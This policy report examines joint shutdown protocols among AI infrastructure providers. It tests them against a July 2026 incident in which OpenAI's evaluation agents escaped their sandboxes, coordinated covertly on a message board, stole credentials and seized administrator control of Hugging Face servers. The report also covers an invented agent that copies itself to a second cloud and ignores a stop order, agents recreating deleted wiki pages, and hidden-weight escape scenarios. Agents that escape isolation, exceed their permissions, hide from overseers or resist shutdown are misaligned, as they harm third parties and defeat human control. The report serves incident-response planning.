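# Pre-agreed triggers and joint shutdown protocols among AI infrastructure providers

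## What each provider controls and what each can see

A joint shutdown protocol, or joint protocol, is an agreement companies make in advance on how to respond when an AI system may be acting outside its operator's control. It specifies which companies act, what signal triggers action, what measures they take and how they restore service afterwards. The parties would be infrastructure providers, meaning firms that supply AI systems with computing, cloud services, data-centre space, network connections or electricity.

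These firms matter because a large AI system cannot run without their equipment. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a computer loads it. In practice, running it takes specialised chips in a data centre, network lines and a lot of power. A few companies own several of these layers, but often each layer belongs to a different firm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five categories of "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. According to Gruetzemacher, an AI system needs all five to function at global scale, though some may be enough on their own to keep it running locally. A protocol among today's providers would cover the first three.

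### From one credential to a whole site

The usual division of sight and power among the parties looks like this. Contracts vary, and one firm may fill several rows.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can stop | What it normally cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests and outputs on its own service, customer by customer | One credential, one customer, or one model across its own service | What copies of the model do elsewhere |
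| Cloud company | Customer identity, hardware rented, hours of use, power draw, traffic volumes | One machine or one account | Which model a customer runs, and what it is doing |
| Data-centre operator | Who enters the building; electricity and cabling for each tenant's racks | Power or cabling to one tenant | Who the tenant's own customers are |
| Network carrier | Source, destination, volume and timing of traffic | Traffic to or from an address, or a whole line | The content of encrypted traffic |
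| Power utility | Total load at the site | The site's supply | What any of the electricity is for |

The developer has the closest view of how a model is used, but only when the model runs on the developer's own service. Its staff can read the model's inputs and outputs and link both to a customer's key, the credential that identifies the customer's program. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure is OpenAI's own and excludes any time between the first sign of trouble and the decision. The system also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure. If a developer has published a model's weights, or someone has stolen them, copies can run on machines that the developer doesn't know about and can't shut down.

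*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the best evidence on what cloud companies can see. It draws on interviews with six commercial providers and a review of the privacy policies of large and small ones. Cloud companies already hold a good deal of information, mostly for billing and maintenance, and some also log how hard each chip is working. From this a provider can probably distinguish a customer who is training a large model from one who is running a finished model for users. In one research setting, classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result would hold in a working data centre, and add that even a 5% error rate may be too high for deciding what to report to a regulator.

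Cloud providers by design do not see the customer's code and data, which also limits what they can stop. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as "highly feasible", and providers do it routinely. They rated cutting off one particular model as impossible at the time unless the provider inspected the customer's work. Confidential computing, in which the chip itself shields a customer's code and data, might eventually let customers prove selected facts about what they are running, but it also makes inspection technically harder for the provider.

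Nobody seems to have done the same exercise for the other three parties, so their rows in the table are based on how such businesses ordinarily work. A data-centre operator that rents space to a cloud provider is its landlord. A carrier can see that two addresses exchange traffic and how much, but little else. A utility reads a meter at the edge of the site, where the loads of all the tenants add up to one figure. Heim and colleagues cite research that identifies types of computing work from power draw alone, but this probably helps only someone who can meter individual machines.

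The parties with the widest reach therefore have the least information, and their measures are also the least selective. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that cutting the power or internet connection of a single building "could be trivially easy". But this also stops every other job in the building, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. A cloud provider can suspend one account without affecting other customers, and a developer can revoke one key without affecting even the rest of that customer's work.

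### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues gave the fullest early account of how providers could be drawn into AI oversight. Governments already work through private intermediaries: airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks keep records and act against illicit payments. Compute providers, their term for firms that make computing available for AI, could play a similar role in four ways. They would secure the models in their care, record how much computing each customer uses, verify that customers' declarations match their use, and enforce rules by restricting access. One enforcement example close to this report's subject is disabling an AI system whose activity is uncontrollable, such as one that behaves like a computer worm.

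However, Heim and colleagues worked out most of the detail for very large training runs, and not all of it carries over. One example is their answer to customers who split a job among several providers so that no single one sees the whole, which the finance industry calls structuring. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If a reporting threshold were set just above what today's best models needed, a customer would have to spread the next run over more than ten providers to stay under it at each one, and it is hard to find that many with enough capacity.

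This is a reasonable argument about training, but such a threshold does little against an agent, which is a model joined to software that lets it take actions. An agent can call a model over the internet from a few rented machines at two clouds and stay far below the threshold at both. Even an agent with its own copy of the weights would need only a small fraction of a training cluster. University of Florida law professor Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that the joining software, known as the harness, may be no more than 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if the first company cuts it off. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping an agent. That may be right, but a protocol could be well worth having even without a guarantee.

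Much has changed since 2024. The paper's American case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Even under that order and the rules proposed to implement it, the government could have forced cloud providers to cut off customers only if they were foreign and had a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Practical concern has also shifted from training runs towards agents already in use, especially since July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers have built their own stop controls, including Control Room. The links between the parties seem to have improved much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, still lists fragmented information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure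 providers as a difficulty for policymakers.

### Loss of control, and what comes before it

Under the same review's demanding definition, loss of control occurs when one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control ...". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), referred to "no clear path to regaining control", which the newer wording replaces with a test of cost.

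Other definitions of loss of control set a much lower threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". On a natural reading, that wording would cover a model that its own developer could not switch off, even if a cloud provider could stop it within a minute by closing an account. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares several more definitions and finds no consensus on any of them.

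The demanding definition is useful for describing the outcome a joint protocol should avoid, but it would be a poor trigger for action. By the time regaining control is extremely difficult, simple measures such as revoking a key or suspending an account have presumably already failed. Providers would have to act earlier, on a suspect AI, meaning a system that some party has reason to think is acting outside its operator's control, before anyone has confirmed it. Many of these cases will probably have ordinary explanations, such as a badly configured script or a customer who has forgotten what they authorised.

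It remains uncertain how close AI systems are to being capable of causing a loss of control. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that they showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It listed passing the identity checks required to rent cloud capacity among the steps that models could not reliably complete. However, the replication test results it charts come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since surpassed, so a cloud provider's sign-up procedure offers less reassurance now than that passage implies.

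### Sharing, reporting and response

Companies can warn each other for different reasons. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which separates three activities that people often treat as one.

Companies, researchers and governments share information continuously and in all directions, to learn and to prevent problems. The Forum's members do so under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. Incident reporting begins only after an event has met a set definition. Reports go one way, typically from a company to an authority within a fixed period, and support oversight. Incident response begins once somebody has identified an incident, and takes place in real time to contain and repair the damage. Who talks to whom during a response depends on the case.

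A joint protocol is a tool for response. It draws on the other two tools, since a cloud provider that has never heard of a kind of attack will be slow to recognise it. But neither of those stops an attack. The Frontier Model Forum cautions against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond.

The brief describes a response led by the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams. It mentions outside help from lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or sector bodies. The list omits cloud providers, carriers and utilities, although Forum members Amazon and Microsoft run two of the largest clouds. The brief therefore gives little guidance on what several infrastructure providers should do within the same 15 minutes.

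### The four parts of a joint protocol

A joint protocol needs incident criteria, a trigger, measures and an all-clear. An invented case shows what each is for.

A small firm that sells accounting software uses an agent to maintain its code. The agent calls a developer's model over the internet, and its harness runs on a server at a cloud company, Northcloud, where the firm lets it rent extra machines as needed. One night the agent uses the firm's stored card details to open an account at a second company, Southcloud. It copies its harness there, obtains a second key to the model, and sets the two copies to restart each other. In the morning an engineer tells the agent to stop, but it carries on. She deletes the server at Northcloud. Twenty minutes later, the copy at Southcloud has rented a new one.

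Neither cloud provider sees all of this. Northcloud's records show a paying customer who deleted one server and rented another, which is routine. Southcloud sees a new customer with a valid card and light use. The developer has the best chance of noticing something odd because it can read the agent's requests, but they arrive under two keys with no obvious connection. A carrier could see encrypted traffic between the two clouds, but such traffic is always common.

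Incident criteria are shared definitions that separate firms use to classify an event and its severity. Without them, Northcloud might log the engineer's phone call as a technical fault while Southcloud treats its part of the incident as card fraud, and the two would follow different procedures at different speeds. Both firms could instead match the facts to a shared entry such as "an agent has obtained computing resources that its operator did not authorise, and the operator's instruction to stop has failed".

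The trigger is the condition that obliges or authorises the parties to act. Here it could be a report from the operator that Northcloud has checked, together with a matching record at another provider. Northcloud shares the addresses the suspect server has contacted, and Southcloud finds that one of them belongs to an account in the same firm's name. Until this exchange, neither provider had both records. Heim and colleagues recognised that providers would need to share information in some such way to detect workloads split between them, and noted that this raises issues of commercial confidentiality and possibly antitrust law. Providers therefore have good reason to agree on the terms of the exchange before an incident.

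The measures are the steps each party then takes. The developer revokes both keys, and the two clouds suspend both accounts but keep the disks as evidence. Revoking the keys alone would not be enough, because the harness could switch to another company's model. The clouds also need to act together. If Southcloud acts an hour after Northcloud, the surviving copy has an hour to rebuild the other one or move to a third cloud. No one needs to disconnect a carrier's line or a building's power, and the protocol should state this so that a nervous data-centre manager does not shut off the power.

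The all-clear is the agreed set of conditions for restoring halted service. Every hour of suspension costs the accounting firm money, because it has customers to serve and its Northcloud account also holds work unrelated to the agent. The protocol might let service resume once both clouds have searched for running copies of the agent and the firm has replaced every credential the agent could have used. Without agreed conditions, Northcloud might restore the account because the firm said it was safe, while Southcloud was still waiting for its lawyers. A copy that everyone missed at a third provider could then log back in with the old password.

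## The argument for agreeing in advance, tested on the July 2026 incident

The two cloud companies in that example could also have sorted matters out by telephone on the day. The case for agreeing in advance rests on five premises:

1. A suspect AI depends on several providers at once.
2. No single provider can both recognise it and stop it.
3. Working out a joint response during the event takes too long.
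4. An advance agreement makes the response faster.
5. The agreement costs less than the harm it averts.

If one firm can recognise and stop a suspect AI by itself, premise 2 fails and the other premises hardly matter. Premises 3 and 4 are separate claims, because even if talks during an emergency are slow, an agreement may not speed them up, for instance if the firm with the key evidence never signed it. Premise 5 is the hardest to check, because it requires estimating both the harm and how often a protocol would cut off innocent customers.

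The best available test is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It involved the systems or customers of at least four companies, two of which have described it in detail.

### How the agents got out

This account relies mainly on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI left its usual safeguards off to see what the models could do at full strength. It ran the agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access. However, the agents could reach Artifactory, a program OpenAI hosted to fetch and store software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

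The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these 198 tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere. They left one another notes inside Artifactory, exploited flaws in it to send requests to the outside world, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, summarises their finding that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did.

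According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events up to 13 July. The evidence on how OpenAI later detected and stopped the agents therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked Artifactory offline. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders revoked the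 agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not realize that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

### The timeline

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time the attack ended comes from Hugging Face's timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes that timeline, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) summarises it.

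| Date in July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt Artifactory |
| 9th | Agents run commands in a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and make it their outside base. They also start storing files in a user's account at a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1 |
| 10th, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face access tokens, which it found in a public dataset |
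| 11th, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens a specially built dataset file and returns its own secrets |
| 11th, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12th | Agents gain administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters |
| 13th, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered; the company cuts off access that day |
| 16th | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
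| 17th | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19th, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring flags odd activity by Artifactory accounts |
| 19th, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20th | The two companies match their evidence |
| 21st | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |
| 23rd–29th | OpenAI shuts down all work with the research model and its relatives, including one version that it had missed at first |

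The accounts disagree on some dates and times. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as Dubach gives it, the agents ran their first administrator-level command on the outside container at 04:01 on 9 July. According to OpenAI's, they first ran code there at 08:30. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI, in a conference presentation, dated its first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than in its report.

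It is also unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, says the company detected it "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to detection on the Saturday before. Both could be right if software raised a signal at the weekend and staff acted on it on Monday. This reading is plausible because Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

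The outside hosts played a passive part. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that a customer had left open an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Modal's own platform and isolation were not breached. At Organization 1, the agents used login details that had already leaked, and OpenAI found no sign that they went beyond that one user's account. OpenAI's report does not mention either host noticing anything at the time.

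Each company acted mostly on systems it owned. Hugging Face closed the two routes into its servers, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI stopped its evaluation runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, disabled the 311 Artifactory repositories that served as the message board, and cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks. Each company also took one step involving a third company's platform. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container at Modal, and OpenAI arranged to preserve and then remove the public files at Organization 1.

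### One host and many borrowed services

The agents used many third-party services. On each compromised Hugging Face server, they left a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds for new instructions. To get information from places they could not reach directly, they had a website-screenshot service load a page, then read the text from the image. They also used paste sites, short-lived network tunnels and a public tool for testing web requests.

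However, none of these services was essential to keeping the agents running. The models ran on OpenAI's research systems, and neither company's account suggests that the weights ever left. Once OpenAI stopped the runs, no model was left to send instructions to the scripts. In July, therefore, premise 1 was true of how far the agents could reach, but not of whether they could keep running. OpenAI's research environment was partly hosted on a public cloud, whose provider could presumably have cut it off, but OpenAI's account of the response describes no action by that provider.

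Premise 2 looks stronger at first. Hugging Face could see an attack and close off its own systems, but it couldn't identify or switch off the model behind it. OpenAI could switch the model off but didn't know that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that the two companies' disclosures, five days apart, described the same intrusion, Hugging Face's as the target and OpenAI's as the operator of the agents.

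But premise 2 is about what a provider can do, and OpenAI could do both. It had the agents' written reasoning, their network traffic and the message board, and its own staff had seen parts of the problem three times by 5 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The failure in July was mostly one of attention and escalation inside one firm. Premise 2 would hold when the developer is not also the host, such as when a model with published or stolen weights runs on rented machines.

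### Where the time went

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control across several clusters in under 13 hours. If the companies had needed half a day of calls between their legal departments to agree on a response, most of the damage would have been done before they acted.

They never held such calls, so the incident does not really test premise 3. Roughly 58 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets and the last attacker action it recovered, and another six days passed before OpenAI began stopping its runs. Neither company knew that the other was involved, so they spent none of this time negotiating who should do what. Even within OpenAI, with nobody else to consult, five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns. During those hours, agents read 956 secrets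 from a cloud store, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account for themselves.

The two companies spoke on 17 July, when OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files saved from Organization 1 and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that it had come across both OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. Two or three identifiers were enough to connect the cases, and the companies did so within a day of comparing them.

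This is the best evidence in the incident for premise 4. Suppose Hugging Face had belonged to a scheme under which victims immediately circulate the addresses and accounts an attacker has used, and members must search their records for them. OpenAI might then have found its own address on the list around 14 July. It could have stopped the runs several days sooner and avoided the compromise of its research cluster on the 19th. It isn't clear when Hugging Face first found the address, so the warning might have come later.

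Hugging Face would have gained much less, because its part of the attack was over by then. A warning would have helped Hugging Face only if it had gone out over the weekend and OpenAI had matched it within hours. Hugging Face reconstructed much of its account from logs it obtained only while removing the agents, so it may not have had enough to share earlier.

An advance agreement could also have saved some time in the investigation. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator's copy of malicious code from an attacker's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours. Developers could agree to give named response teams access without those filters during an incident. Hugging Face instead concludes that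 defenders should have a capable model of their own ready, which also keeps stolen credentials in house and requires no agreement with anyone.

Legal risk may be a better reason to agree on terms in advance. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and Schneier has asked why OpenAI should not face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. A developer that suspects its own model therefore has good reason to call its lawyers before it calls the victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the break-in and told the public a day later. Other companies might be slower, and a prior commitment to notify a victim within hours would make silence harder to justify.

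Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and previously studied how people communicate in disasters, compares the Hugging Face case with a second incident. Other OpenAI agents, which had read-only web access, found a way to write to a dormant German-language programming wiki and made about 17,000 edits there from May onwards. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents created backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ". Simon thinks both incidents exposed a failure to coordinate among the responsible organisations as well as unwanted coordination among agents. He calls for AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators to write a joint procedure with a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of the evidence and set terms for independent access to it.

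Most of the failures Simon lists concern disclosure. Outside investigators produced the fullest account of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI could redact it, the underlying records remain sealed, and the public learned of both incidents late. These complaints are sound, but Simon does not say who should switch off what. His precedent is a joint procedure that Israeli and Jordanian emergency workers developed around a simulated earthquake. In his cross-border exercise, a team using social media found about 95% of the simulated casualties, while a team using only conventional methods found 86%. This suggests that a shared channel helps in an emergency, but the exercise did not compare teams with and without an advance agreement. *The Crowd in the Machine* therefore supports agreed definitions and evidence-sharing better than it supports a joint shutdown.

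The wiki case also shows a limit to premise 4. Agents will use whatever they can write to, and the moderator of an old hobby site is unlikely to join an agreement among cloud companies and carriers. The owners of the screenshot service and the paste sites are also unlikely to join.

### Whether better monitoring by one firm would have been enough

OpenAI could have avoided the break-in by watching its own agents more closely. In chain-of-thought monitoring, software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and flags signs of cheating or intrusion. OpenAI already did this for many training runs and most internal coding work, but not for the evaluations involved here. It claims that its current monitors would have caught the agents' initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. If "the breach" refers to the first leak of secrets, the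 page would have gone out by the early hours of 10 July, before the agents found the 14 access tokens.

One reason to discount this claim is that OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight. Another is that it improved its monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour during the investigation, so the test may partly use the examples that shaped the system. A page also does not stop anything by itself. Staff looked into alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but they let the run continue after the first, and cyber evaluations were running again two days after the second. OpenAI has since told staff to pause a suspect activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, which should help if they follow this instruction under pressure.

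Even so, the July incident supports monitoring more strongly than it supports a joint protocol. If staff had been paged on 10 July and had acted promptly, Hugging Face would have been completely protected, whereas a joint protocol would probably have spared only OpenAI's own cluster. A developer that can afford only one should choose monitoring.

The conclusion is narrow because OpenAI was the developer, the operator and, for practical purposes, the host of the suspect AI, and few cases will be so easy for one firm to end. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was running a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. If it had been an open-weight model on rented servers, no developer would have been reading its reasoning, and no monitoring team would have been paged. The cloud company could have stopped it by closing an account, but probably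 would not have known which one without help from Hugging Face, Modal or Organization 1. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the capabilities its own models showed in July. If that is right, premises 1 and 2 will fit future incidents better than they fit this one.

### What an agreement would have cost, and saved

The July incident gives only a rough idea of one side of the comparison in premise 5. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's databases, messaging system and cloud accounts. But the only customer content they reached at Hugging Face was five datasets that appear to relate to cybersecurity evaluations, and the company found no tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers. Neither company has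 published what the clean-up cost.

The harm was real but moderate, and a joint protocol would have averted only part of it. These facts alone make it hard to justify an elaborate agreement with automatic shutdowns. A short agreement might be worthwhile, with a list of emergency contacts, a format for sharing an attacker's addresses, and a promise to search for those addresses within a few hours. The case for a more elaborate one depends on how likely worse incidents are, and nobody has good data on that.

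The incident also suggests how a hasty protocol could harm bystanders. On 13 July, those who appeared most responsible were a Modal customer, an Organization 1 user and several Hugging Face account holders, all victims whose accounts or machines the agents were using. Suspending those accounts might have been sensible, but a rule that cut off every account involved in an attack would have affected these victims before it reached OpenAI. Wrongful shutdowns count among the harms to be weighed in premise 5, and they could outweigh the protocol's benefits if they are frequent.

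### Prevention first

A more basic objection, whether one company acts or ten do, is that a shutdown comes after the damage. On this view, firms should put their effort into permissions, which strictly limit what an agent may do, and isolation, which strictly limits which systems it can reach.

The July record supports much of this. On 11 July the agents had live Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the first server leaked its secrets. A group of companies is unlikely to agree on anything in 26 minutes, even with a protocol. Ordinary security failures also helped the agents at almost every step. OpenAI gave many sandboxes the same Artifactory credential and let Artifactory reach the internet. A Modal customer required no login, and Hugging Face users left working tokens in a public dataset. Hugging Face's dataset servers held credentials that gave them far more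 access than they needed. Better security at any of several points might have ended the attack early, without anyone having to recognise a suspect AI.

The main reply is that prevention fails too. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by chaining together flaws that nobody knew about. After the outage in early July, its engineers removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. The rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet through it less than 47 hours later. OpenAI concluded that no single control should count as fully robust, and that companies need independent layers of prevention, detection and mitigation. One would expect the company to say so after its sandbox failed, but the agents' return within two days of the rebuild supports the conclusion.

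A shutdown could still have limited the damage after the attack began. More than 11 hours separated the first leaked secret from the first command on a Hugging Face server, and the agents took about another 33 hours to download the source code. A shutdown within half a day would have come too late to protect some credentials but would have saved most of the rest. It would also have needed a thorough clean-up, because on 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again.

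The reply shows that companies need a way to stop an agent after isolation fails, but not that they need to act jointly. A company that still gives its agents shared credentials and an open path to the internet should fix that first, because it can do so this week without asking anyone. Negotiating a protocol with other firms takes much longer, but it draws largely on different people, mainly lawyers and incident responders, so the two efforts compete less than the objection implies.

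## What has been proposed, and whom each proposal would bind

Infrastructure providers that wanted to negotiate a joint shutdown protocol could borrow from several published plans, but most of these would bind AI developers or give new powers to governments. Cloud companies, carriers and utilities appear in them mainly as owners of equipment that an official might order them to switch off.

A company considering any of these plans would want to know whom it binds, what triggers it, what measures the parties must then take, who decides, and what it leaves open. The plans are generally most detailed about the measures and least detailed about the triggers.

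### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's scheme, published in May 2026, is the most detailed on what to shut down. It applies only to loss of control under the demanding definition. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, and the only option is to have made infrastructure harder to take over in advance. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, the right response depends on the cause.

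Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial when an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental when it results from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them. An accidental loss might occur if many agents acted faster than people could supervise them, or competed for electricity until it ran out.

He recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are pre-set halts, usually automatic and temporary, that take effect when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Stock exchanges use them in a crash, and nuclear plants have a similar mechanism for shutting down a reactor. Circuit breakers suit accidents because the danger comes from systems reacting to one another too quickly, and it ends once something breaks the connection. People can then investigate and restore service.

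For adversaries, Gruetzemacher recommends an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe measures that each require stronger evidence or higher authority. Because an adversary adapts to whatever people do, each measure stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where a ladder also signals resolve. Here it is mainly meant to keep the response proportionate and ensure that someone with enough authority approves each step. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, whereas preparing to escalate would require approval at the national security level.

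The distinction is useful, but responders may find it hard to apply in the first hours. The July 2026 incident fits both descriptions. The agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which resembles one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident. They also regained access after OpenAI's staff removed it, as an adversary would. OpenAI in effect treated the problem as an accident when it rebuilt the service and quickly resumed its evaluations in early July. If OpenAI had kept the evaluations stopped until it understood what the agents had been doing, as the escalatory approach requires, it would probably have prevented the break-in.

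Gruetzemacher does not cover detection or verification, so responders would need another way to tell whether they faced an accident or an adversary. The safer default is probably to halt quickly, as for an accident, and restore slowly, as for an adversary, although this would mean longer outages for customers who had done nothing wrong. Gruetzemacher suggests a partial version of slow restoration, in which systems restart in a "safe mode" after a circuit breaker trips and stay there until checks are complete.

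A circuit breaker doesn't suit one of his accidental cases, which he calls slow capture. In this case, people come to depend on AI over many years and lose the skills and institutions they would need to manage without it. This could happen without a sudden jump in any measured quantity, so there may be nothing to trip the breaker.

### Three severity classes

Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes, according to how much disruption to infrastructure they justify.

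| Class | Disruption justified | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation of software, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against the suspect one |
| 1 | Significant restrictions, such as closing cloud regions or parts of a network | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Division or shutdown of networks, denial of computing, a coordinated international response |
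| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

The July incident would be Class 0 in scale, because OpenAI could end it by stopping its own evaluation runs. The invented case of the accounting firm's agent is harder to classify. Each of the two cloud companies only has to suspend one account, which is far less disruptive than closing a data centre. But they have to act at the same time, and Gruetzemacher associates that kind of coordination with Class 1.

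He expects few cases in between because he thinks an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve many agents or widely scattered copies, so responders would seldom need to restrict just two or three sites. That may hold for a catastrophe, but an agent can rent a few machines at each of several clouds long before it becomes catastrophic. A joint protocol would probably call most often for small, selective measures by several firms at once. Providers would therefore most need detail on these measures, which the scheme covers in the least detail.

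His examples of adversarial incidents are more helpful here. They vary by how capable the AI system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. The most urgent is what he calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period after a capable system has escaped but before it has set up backup copies. The system still depends on identifiable computers then, so closing accounts might be enough to stop it. Another example is a swarm of modestly capable agents spread across clouds and home devices, which is hard to eradicate even though each agent is easy to stop.

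Gruetzemacher warns against automatic triggers for Class 2. A shutdown on that scale would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so a false alarm would be catastrophic. He would reserve such a shutdown for imminent human disempowerment, and require extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political authority. However, his summary of the scheme lists cross-border shutdowns as the circuit-breaker response to a Class 2 accident.

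He also allows exceptions. Automatic triggers with extreme thresholds might make sense if a loss of control had already damaged people's ability to carry out the measures. Operators might also need standing instructions to shut down if they could not reach anyone in charge. But communications also fail in storms and ordinary cyberattacks, and a utility that cut off power whenever it lost contact with the government would make those emergencies much worse. In an agreement among companies, the warning should probably apply without exceptions, and automatic triggers should control only measures that a company can reverse within minutes.

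The same caution applies to his rule that a circuit breaker should fail safe, meaning that it should disconnect by default if the breaker itself is compromised. This is sensible for a single account, but for a whole cloud region, damage to the breaker could cause a major outage.

After a system has been stopped, Gruetzemacher requires "threat neutralization", in which responders eliminate the threat before they lift the restrictions. He imagines an AI system that has hidden pieces of its weights on thousands of home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when restrictions ease. This is speculative, but the July incident included a much milder version, in which agents running on one OpenAI model used key material that earlier agents had left behind.

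### Agreements among developers

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed an agreement among competitors in September 2023. It would bind the developers of the most capable AI models and has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside bodies, test models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or designing biological weapons.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
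3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models too.
4. The developer investigates the failure and adds safety measures.
5. Developers resume work only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

Developers would pause training and release, stop publishing related research, and restrict access to similar models already in use. Access can't be restricted if anyone can download the weights, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of their most capable models.

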